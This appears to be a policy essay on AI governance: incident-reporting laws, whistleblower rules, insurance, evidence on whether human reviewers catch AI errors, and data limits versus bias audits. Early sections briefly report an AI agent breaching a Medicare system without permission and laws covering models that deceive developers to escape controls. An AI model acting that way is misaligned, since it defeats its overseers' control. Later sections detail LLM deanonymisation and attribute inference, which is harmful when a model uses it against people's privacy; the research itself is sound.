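| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | The national regulator where the incident happened | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
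| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |

The definition of an incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. Under California's SB 53, theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception counts if a model deceives its own developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agent in the Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report it under California's or New York's law. The EU's voluntary code comes closer to requiring a report because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day limit. But the report would have gone to the AI Office in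 Brussels, and none of these laws required anyone to warn Australia.

Australia's proposed wording would cover near misses, which reveal a fault before it causes serious harm. But it could also produce many trivial reports, since models often do small things that their developers did not intend. Legislators could limit the reporting duty to cases where a model has entered a system without permission or evaded a control, whether or not it did any damage.

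Only the EU's rule for high-risk systems clearly covers the everyday decisions in which AI affects most people. Unlawful discrimination by a benefits model could count as a serious incident because it infringes fundamental rights. But the model's developer would first have to recognise the discrimination, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

The EU requires faster reporting for cybersecurity. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers of digital products have had to send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe security incident has occurred. A fuller notice must follow within 72 hours and a final report later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). This lets companies raise the alarm before they understand what happened. An AI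 law could copy this procedure. OpenAI itself calls for harmonised rules on transparency and accountability in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

### Whistleblowers, registers, impact assessments and insurance

A reporting duty relies on a company to report itself, which its managers may prefer not to do. Whistleblower protection makes it safer for staff to speak up. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees who warn the authorities, or people with power inside the company, of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on their response to the warning. But the law protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the Medicare breach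 would probably not have been protected.

Public registers help outsiders discover which systems exist. The Netherlands opened one for government algorithms in December 2022. Public bodies use it to describe what each system is for, what data it uses and what part people play in the decision. With such an entry, a journalist could have asked about the childcare benefits model years earlier. But agencies write their own entries, and in 2017 the Dutch tax administration wrongly denied that it selected people by nationality. A register is therefore more useful if somebody has the power to check the entries.

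An impact assessment makes an organisation explain a system's likely effects before using it. Canadian federal agencies have to complete one for automated systems that make or support certain administrative decisions. They answer a questionnaire about matters such as the data, the people affected and how easily the agency could reverse a mistake. The answers place the system on one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties. At the two highest, a person has to make the final decision. Since the agency fills in the form itself, it has a reason to choose answers that put the system on a lower level, but it must also publish the results, which at least lets critics dispute those answers.

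Insurance addresses another weakness of liability, that the damage may exceed what a company can pay. A developer that would go bankrupt after a $10 billion accident has little financial reason to prevent a $100 billion one. The EU directive allows, but does not require, member states to compensate people who cannot collect because the manufacturer is insolvent, preferably without public money. A law can also require companies to carry insurance, which gives insurers a reason to inspect them, set conditions and charge careless companies more.

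The American nuclear industry shows how this can work for rare disasters. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large nuclear power plant has to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large plants share the excess, up to a combined total of about $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at that amount, so the public or the victims could have to bear any further costs.

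*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a similar pool for AI, an insurer that the frontier companies would own together. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and fund shared safety research. Each company would have money at stake in its competitors' conduct, and the companies' engineers could judge a safeguard better than most outside insurers. But there are only a few frontier developers to share the cost of an accident, compared with dozens of nuclear reactors, so one disaster could exhaust the pool. The members would also write their own standards, and all of them would save money if those standards were lenient.

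## Do human reviewers catch a system's errors?

Human review is meant to prevent harm in individual cases, which works only if reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Supporters and critics agree that adding a reviewer does not guarantee that errors will be caught. Supporters attribute failures to poor design. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a seminar on human oversight, describes effective oversight as something an organisation has to build deliberately, as one layer in a larger risk-management system. Critics think the law requires reviewers to do something that people are bad at, however well an organisation trains and equips them.

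### How reviewers go wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of automation bias. Reviewers make omission errors when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors when they act on its wrong advice despite evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured commission errors. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because no real AI system produced the suggestions,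 the experiment measures how readily doctors defer to advice they believe comes from AI, not how often AI misleads them at work.

Reviewers outside the laboratory also agree with their systems most of the time. VioGén is a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. In Catalonia, staff agree with RisCanvi, which predicts whether prison inmates will reoffend, 96.8% of the time, yet only 18% of its positive predictions are right, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. These figures don't prove that the reviewers failed. If most inmates get a low score and most low scores are correct, a careful reviewer will agree with nearly all of them. Interpreting an agreement rate therefore requires a count of the errors the reviewer could have found.

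Errors are harder to catch when they are rare and reviewers have many outputs to check. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that vigilance declines when failures are rare, so a more accurate system can make its reviewers less attentive. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer reads 99 good ones for each bad one. High volume can also leave little time for each check. Content moderators who review social media posts flagged by software, for example, may have only seconds for each item.

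Reviewers who rely on a system may also lose the skill they need to check it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in Poland, doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into use. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of a system that points out polyps. Inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before they had the system, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after they stopped using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the first and last figures were not significantly different. Experienced doctors' results barely changed. However, the margin of error does not rule out a modest loss, and most of the doctors used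 the system for only about 100 procedures, so longer use might have a different effect.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overrule good advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and people are prone to it once they have seen a system make a mistake. It may help to explain the results of a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with the language model GPT-4 and some without. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Either the physicians rejected good answers or they did not know how to get them from the model. In two later trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with a model than without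 one, but not reliably better than the model alone.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

Green argues that lawmakers have written human oversight into policy without checking whether people can provide it. Of the 41 policy documents in Green's survey, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 rely on officials' discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that reviewers can overrule the system, understand it and weigh other information.

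Green finds little evidence that human review works. Police in London judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override a risk tool's advice to release a defendant, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green also draws on a paradox Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine.

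Green also argues that ineffective oversight causes harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, the risk tool that ProPublica examined, when sentencing offenders, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence on the ground that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular. There is no point in using a score unless it is allowed to change sentences, in which case its accuracy matters, and a judge's discretion does not make it more accurate.

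Green's alternative, institutional oversight, would keep human reviewers but require an agency to get public approval for the tool and show evidence that people can oversee it. Developers would gather that evidence by studying how lay people use the tool in a laboratory, and then how practitioners use it. The agency could adopt the tool only if the results suggested that reviewers can do what the policy expects of them and that decisions improve. It would keep monitoring both afterwards.

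The right amount of human involvement would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the evidence supports the tool. People alone should make a decision that needs a lot of discretion if the tool is unreliable. A decision that follows fixed rules could rely mostly on a reliable tool, and too much human involvement there might make the results worse. Green would ban some uses, such as face recognition by police.

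The proposal makes sense even if Green is too pessimistic about reviewers, because good reviewers would pass the test. Green's pessimism is easier to dispute than the proposal. Much of the evidence for it comes from experiments with lay people and studies of judges, and Green acknowledges an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

### Experiments with human–AI teams

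Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested what happens when people can correct an algorithm. In 2021 they asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and chose advice from either a statistical model or another person. They knew that advice from either source was wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. Some participants had to submit the advice unchanged, while the others could adjust it.

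Being able to adjust the model's predictions made participants more likely to choose it. Those who couldn't adjust them chose the model 66% of the time, and the share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could. But the adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. Participants changed the recommendations with the largest errors less often than the others (60% versus 64%), and by smaller amounts when they did.

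These reviewers failed as a safeguard against badly wrong recommendations, but the experiment gave them little chance to succeed. They had the same nine facts as the model and never learned whether their earlier answers had been right. A recommendation was badly wrong when a student had done much better or worse than the profile suggested, and reviewers could hardly have known that from the profile. By contrast, the person who reviews the Colorado tenant's case can read findings that the scoring system never had. A more capable model than the simple one in the experiment would have made fewer errors, but reviewers would have had no better way to find them.

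Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed differences in standard deviations so that they could compare tasks scored in different ways. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. On decision tasks this loss was 0.27, while tasks such as writing or making images showed a small gain that could be due to chance.

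The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. With photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

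Most of the systems in these experiments are older than the language models that professionals now use. As models improve, more tasks probably fall into the group where a reviewer lowered average accuracy. Newer models also write fluently and confidently, which could make their errors more persuasive, although *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy by making many small mistakes could still be worth having if they prevented a few disasters, but Sele and Chugunova's participants did the reverse.

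Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the pooled result and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along, and the typical study had no practice round and only 30 trials. When people received both feedback and explanations, people working with AI tended to beat the better of human or AI alone by 0.30, but with explanations and no feedback they fell short by 0.31. The 0.30 estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. No study deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the gap.

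If reviewers do miss errors because they lack feedback, the problem will be hard to fix for many consequential decisions. A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, so someone who reviews a mistaken refusal may never learn it was wrong.

### Professionals who use language models

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone and then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical sources and cites them. The physicians then judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and gave their own final answer. For this experiment, CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model well behind today's best.

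The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. When physicians thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the errors with convincing citations may have been harder to spot for other reasons. The physicians had all recorded their own answer before they saw CORA's. Green and the EDPS both consider this practice promising, and Colorado's August draft would have rewarded it under Standard 1, but here it did not stop physicians from giving up correct answers.

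People who oversee AI agents have to check a long series of actions as well as a final answer. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 participants supervised agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their success at finding defects varied a lot from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same.

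A better interface may not make reviewers more accurate. In the last of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants used a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An organisation that relied on its reviewers' opinions would probably have concluded that the interface helped. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most research on oversight has been theoretical or based on artificial tasks, and that researchers are only starting to study how people oversee AI at work.

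### Whether explanations help

Explanations of a system's outputs made no significant difference overall in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, though many policies assume that they help reviewers catch more errors. Sometimes explanations do harm. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The clinicians' choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

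The form of an AI's explanation may affect how accurate reviewers are. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis without a real explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI. The list improved accuracy by only 2.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

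The list also made radiologists more likely to accept a mistake. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, those who saw the list accepted that choice in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the justification was sound. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong advice in 30% of cases, which was no better than the 25% to 31% among those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned this way and in 65% when it ranked a list. In cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, the radiologists who saw the reasoning had no significant advantage.

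An explanation is most useful if the reviewer can check it against something the system did not produce. If a Dutch caseworker had seen that the distance to the childcare centre had raised a family's score, they could have looked up the address. They could not have checked a fluent paragraph about the family's risk in this way.

### Child-welfare workers who corrected the algorithm

Child-welfare offices provide the best evidence that review can work. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its hotline staff a tool that uses county records to score the risk to a child from 1 to 20. Staff decide which reports to investigate, but need a supervisor's approval to turn down some of the highest-scoring ones. The county later discovered that a fault had corrupted some of the tool's input data, so staff had seen some incorrect scores.

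De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's allegation, which the tool did not use, and they could look up the county's records themselves. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so the study was only a limited test of how staff would handle a serious error.

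*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. They could consult a risk score for a randomly selected group of families. Children in this group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. The workers did not simply send investigators to the families with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score drew their attention to information it did not cover, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

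Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm would have alone. They could not test this directly, because letting the algorithm make the decisions was legally and practically impossible. The trial also measured the quality of decisions, not how many of the algorithm's errors the workers caught. But it is stronger evidence than a laboratory task because it followed real children and decisions.

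The algorithm in this trial was a fairly simple statistical model, like the one whose predictions Sele and Chugunova's participants made worse. The main difference was that the child-welfare workers had information the model lacked, understood what went into the score, and discussed each case with colleagues.

### What reviewers need

The EDPS lists a dozen mistaken assumptions about human oversight and illustrates each with a case or a study. In five of the cases, the people in charge lacked something that the child-welfare workers had, or had reasons not to use it:

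| Mistaken assumption | Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | In 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted | An outside advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used it |
| Reviewers have the means to override the system | From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups | Advisers had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides |
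| Reviewers are able to do the task | In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona | The safety driver was watching a television show, and Uber's design did too little to keep drivers attentive |
| Reviewers want to protect the people affected | From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients | Staff had targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy |
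| Reviewers can make up for a poor system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe cancer treatments in a number of cases | Many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it |

Supporters of review can fairly blame most of these failures on management. The Polish advisers might have corrected more errors with fewer cases and a manager who welcomed overrides. But even reviewers who are free to disagree with a system may not protect the people it affects. The EDPS reports on experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without this feature. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests above fairness.

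This evidence suggests that a reviewer needs information the system didn't use, enough time to consider it, the authority to disagree without being punished, and feedback on past decisions. The information probably matters most, because a reviewer who sees only the system's data and score has to guess which outputs are wrong, even with plenty of time and authority. Organisations should therefore put reviewers where people know something the system doesn't, such as in appeals with new evidence, and expect little from review elsewhere. There is less evidence for feedback because few researchers have studied it.

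### Reviewers who take the blame

A reviewer who cannot prevent a failure may still be held responsible for it. In the first known case of its kind in the United States, Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. As Green recounts, all three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but he blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

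Although the detective could have investigated more carefully, the department's leaders had chosen a tool that was wrong 24 times out of 25, and the discipline Green describes fell on the people who used it. Green argues that human oversight policies encourage this by letting an organisation praise the algorithm when it works and blame the reviewer when it fails. Austria's employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public raised concerns, it described the tool as only a "second opinion".

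The EDPS wants investigators to look for the cause of an error in the whole arrangement. If an operator misses a critical alert, for example, they should ask why the operator had so many alerts and why the procedures did not help. Accountability rules can support or undermine this approach. If a company can escape liability by showing that an employee approved the output, it benefits from having a reviewer who approves everything. A rule that holds the company responsible for the reviewer's workload, training and tools would remove that advantage.

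### Tests that could settle the dispute

Airports already use a test that other organisations could copy. Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners find out at once whether they caught or missed one, so the test also gives them feedback that most reviewers lack.

A benefits office could run a similar test with old files for which it knows the right answer. It would attach a wrong score to some of them, mix them all into the caseworkers' normal queue, and count how many wrong scores the caseworkers caught and how many correct scores they overturned. The office would remove the test files before any decision took effect, so nobody's payments would be at risk. It would need a fair number of files to get a precise estimate. If caseworkers caught 45 out of 50 wrong scores, their true success rate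 could still be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. People who manage AI agents could plant defects in code in the same way.

Organisations could also publish how often their reviewers override the system, provided they say how often the overrides were right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Two teams of reviewers each override 50 of the decisions, a rate of 5%. The first team is right about 40 of its overrides, which reduces the errors to 70. The second is right about only 10, which increases them to 130. Green also proposes that agencies check whether reviewers override the system more often for some racial groups than for others.

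Judging the overrides requires knowing the right answer. Sometimes it becomes clear later, as when a child goes to hospital. In other cases, a separate panel could decide a sample of files afresh without seeing the score or the reviewer's decision. Planted errors are also limited, because they cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

The most informative test of human review would give the same planted errors to two groups of reviewers, one working under ordinary conditions and the other with independent information, more time and regular feedback. If the second group caught far more errors without overturning correct outputs more often, supporters would be right that better design can fix human review. If both groups missed most of the errors, lawmakers would have to stop treating a reviewer's approval as protection.

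## Is it better to restrict a system's data or to test its results?

Data limits and independent audits don't rely on a reviewer's attention, so they look more promising where reviewers miss errors. But they can conflict. An audit for discrimination compares results across groups, so auditors need to know who belongs to which group, and a data limit can remove that information. In 2019 the Dutch benefits office began to delete its records of second nationality, which it did not need. Anyone checking later whether the office had investigated dual nationals more often than other parents would have needed those records.

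Discrimination law also applies to results. In the EU and in many areas of American law, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages one group without good reason. A lender therefore can't prove it treats people fairly just by showing that it never recorded their ethnicity. The GDPR requires personal data to be limited to what is necessary, but also "adequate". In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out that adequacy can mean processing more data, often about underrepresented groups.

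### How a model works out a missing attribute

Suppose a bank deletes ethnicity from its loan records but keeps names and postcodes. Of the people with a certain surname, 60% belong to an ethnic minority, so the odds that an applicant with that surname belongs to that minority are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Members of the minority are four times as likely as other people to live in the applicant's postcode, which raises the odds to 1.5 × 4 = 6. The probability that the applicant belongs to the minority is therefore six in seven, or 86%. This calculation assumes that surname and postcode are unrelated within each group.

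This method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), normally requires figures on how common each surname is in each ethnic group. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaced those figures with lists of names generated by language models. The results were about as good in tests on voter files, the 1900 US census and Lebanon's voter registry, so the method now works in places that never published such figures.

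A lending model can discriminate without calculating anyone's ethnicity. If the bank's past decisions disadvantaged a minority, names and postcodes will help predict those decisions, and the model can learn to use them. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this "redundant encoding" and warns that months of online activity can encode a person's group without anyone noticing.

Leaving out the sensitive attribute has unpredictable effects. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested this in four public policy settings. In the two education settings, the gaps between groups shrank but did not disappear. Nothing changed in the housing safety setting, and in the one on inmates' mental health, removing race made the models slightly less fair on average.

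### What language models infer from ordinary text

Language models can find such clues in everyday writing. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then asked Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model, to guess three attributes from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones:

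| Attribute | Llama 3.3 | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Many of the mistakes followed stereotypes. The model treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and recognised only half of the women. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A company that used these guesses to target job advertisements would invade some people's privacy and misclassify others.

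A single conversation reveals much less. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2.6, a more recent open-weight model, guess seven user attributes from each of 7,481 conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two attributes, gender and English proficiency. They also gave three smaller models different conversations and then asked what salary the user should request. Where groups differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged about $360, while individual conversations could change the answer by up to $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's background did, although topics partly acted as proxies for background.

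Models can also work out who wrote a text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. AI agents with web access correctly identified 67% of the users, and about 90% of the names they gave were right. The cost was $1 to $4 per user. These users had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

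In some cases a model can identify an anonymous author from a single text, without web access. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, one at a time. It named the author of 55% of them, although neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. The method works for people who have published a lot. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, could not identify the author of any of the 91 stories by writers it did not know. People who delete their posts now cannot remove them from existing models.

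These experiments weaken the case for rules that act only at collection. Barring an employer from asking about religion achieves little if the employer can keep years of staff messages and have a model guess each person's religion from them. Removing names from chat logs also doesn't make them anonymous. Limiting the amount of text still helps. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether two podcast transcripts came from the same speaker. Cutting one transcript to 50 words made the best models worse at this, but they could still do it.

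The law could also forbid companies from inferring or using the attribute, whatever data they start from. Enforcing this kind of data limit would require an audit, because a regulator would have to examine what the system does with the data.

### How much accuracy data limits cost

Companies often say that they need all their data to keep a system accurate. In an early study, Biega and colleagues measured how withholding data affected recommendations, using film ratings from about 2,500 people. They trained recommender systems on the full data of 70% of these people, then gave the systems only some of the ratings from the rest. When they provided 15 randomly chosen ratings per person, withholding 79% of the data on average, ranking quality fell from 0.777 to 0.762 with one standard method, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With another method it did not fall significantly, partly because of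 the experiment's design.

The average loss was small, but some individuals lost much more. Results varied most for people with few ratings. In Biega and colleagues' data, people who had the most accurate predictions beforehand tended to lose the most, which contradicts the researchers' suggestion that the largest losses would fall on people whom the system already served badly. Characteristics such as the number of ratings explained little of the variation, so a company could not easily tell in advance whom a data limit would hurt.

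Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, measured how much of each person's history a system had to keep to stay within 2% of its original quality. Across two film datasets and one song dataset, EASE, one of the most accurate methods, needed 49% to 67% of the history, while ItemKNN, an older method, needed 16% to 49%. To lose no quality, EASE needed about 98% or more.

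What counts as "necessary" data therefore depends on how much loss somebody is willing to accept, and the GDPR sets no figure. A strict regulator might demand that a music service accept a 2% loss and delete a third of its data, while the service might insist on no loss and keep nearly everything. People with short histories could give up only a smaller share, so a fixed cut for everyone would affect newer users most. The procedure also starts from the full history, so a company has to hold the data before it can find out which parts it doesn't need.

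A company may even gain from using less data. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, careful selection can often improve performance and lower costs. Crude selection is riskier for minorities. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a privacy filter that removes some training examples to stop a model from memorising them. On a toy dataset of coloured digits, the filter removed mostly examples from the minority groups, and the model became less useful for those groups. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025), a statistical analysis, shows more generally that when a model learns from limited data, a small overall loss can hide a larger shift in which group bears the errors.

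None of these studies measured the effect of strict data limits on decisions about loans, jobs or benefits. A bad film recommendation does little harm, so a 2% loss that is trivial there might matter in a tool that detects cancer. The closest evidence is the 2021 comparison of policy settings, in which removing the sensitive attribute moderately reduced precision in one education setting and did not affect accuracy in the housing one.

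### A health-care algorithm that did not use race

The best-known case for testing results comes from American hospitals. Many of them used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Its designers deliberately left out race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

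At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme, and at that threshold Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold, but would have made up 46.5% if the algorithm had treated equally sick patients equally.

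The algorithm was biased because its designers wanted to find people with the greatest health needs but trained it to predict future medical costs, which are easy to measure. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, so it ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers and the manufacturer reduced the bias by 84% by changing the target to a combination of health and cost.

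Removing more inputs would not have fixed this, because the model would still have predicted costs. The researchers, who had not built the algorithm, found the fault because they had unusually detailed records: the algorithm's inputs and scores, and the patients' bills, diagnoses, test results and self-reported race. They could not have compared the groups using only the algorithm's inputs, which did not include race.

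### The AI Act's exception for bias testing

The EU has tried to allow such tests. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, religion or health, but the original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed it to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened the exception. It has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

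The wider exception covers bias detection in AI models as well as systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The European Parliament had wanted to include deployers too, which makes sense, because a bank that buys a scoring system has the customers whose results need checking. The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary, and the organisation has to:

- consider non-sensitive or artificial data first
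- replace names and other identifiers with codes
- control who has access and limit any sharing
- delete the data promptly.

In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for these uses to remain strictly necessary and narrowly defined, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

The amendment permits testing but does not require it, so a company that fears what a test might show can decide not to run one. Article 10 of the AI Act does require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but the same amendment postponed this duty until December 2, 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even with the exception, a lender that has never recorded ethnicity has to ask its customers, get the data from another organisation, or estimate it.

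If a developer deletes the data as soon as it has corrected a bias, an auditor may be unable to confirm a year later that the correction worked. The developer could keep the totals for each group and the code that calculated them, but the auditor would then have to trust that the underlying records were right.

### How to test for bias without exposing the data

Under separate custody, an organisation keeps sensitive data away from the people who build and use its system. A bank, for example, would store its customers' ethnicity in a different database from their loan applications, and only a small testing team could link the two. Developers could not train the model on ethnicity, and loan officers would never see it. But the data still exist, so thieves could steal them, and the bank's managers could later use them for something else.

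A trusted third party gives stronger protection against the bank itself. The bank would send its decisions to a statistics agency that already holds ethnicity data, with a code in place of each name. The agency would match the two sets of records and return only the refusal rate for each ethnic group. The bank would never learn any customer's ethnicity, but the agency would hold a file that links ethnicity to finances. Someone would also have to pay the agency and make sure the bank sent all its decisions, including those that reflected badly on it.

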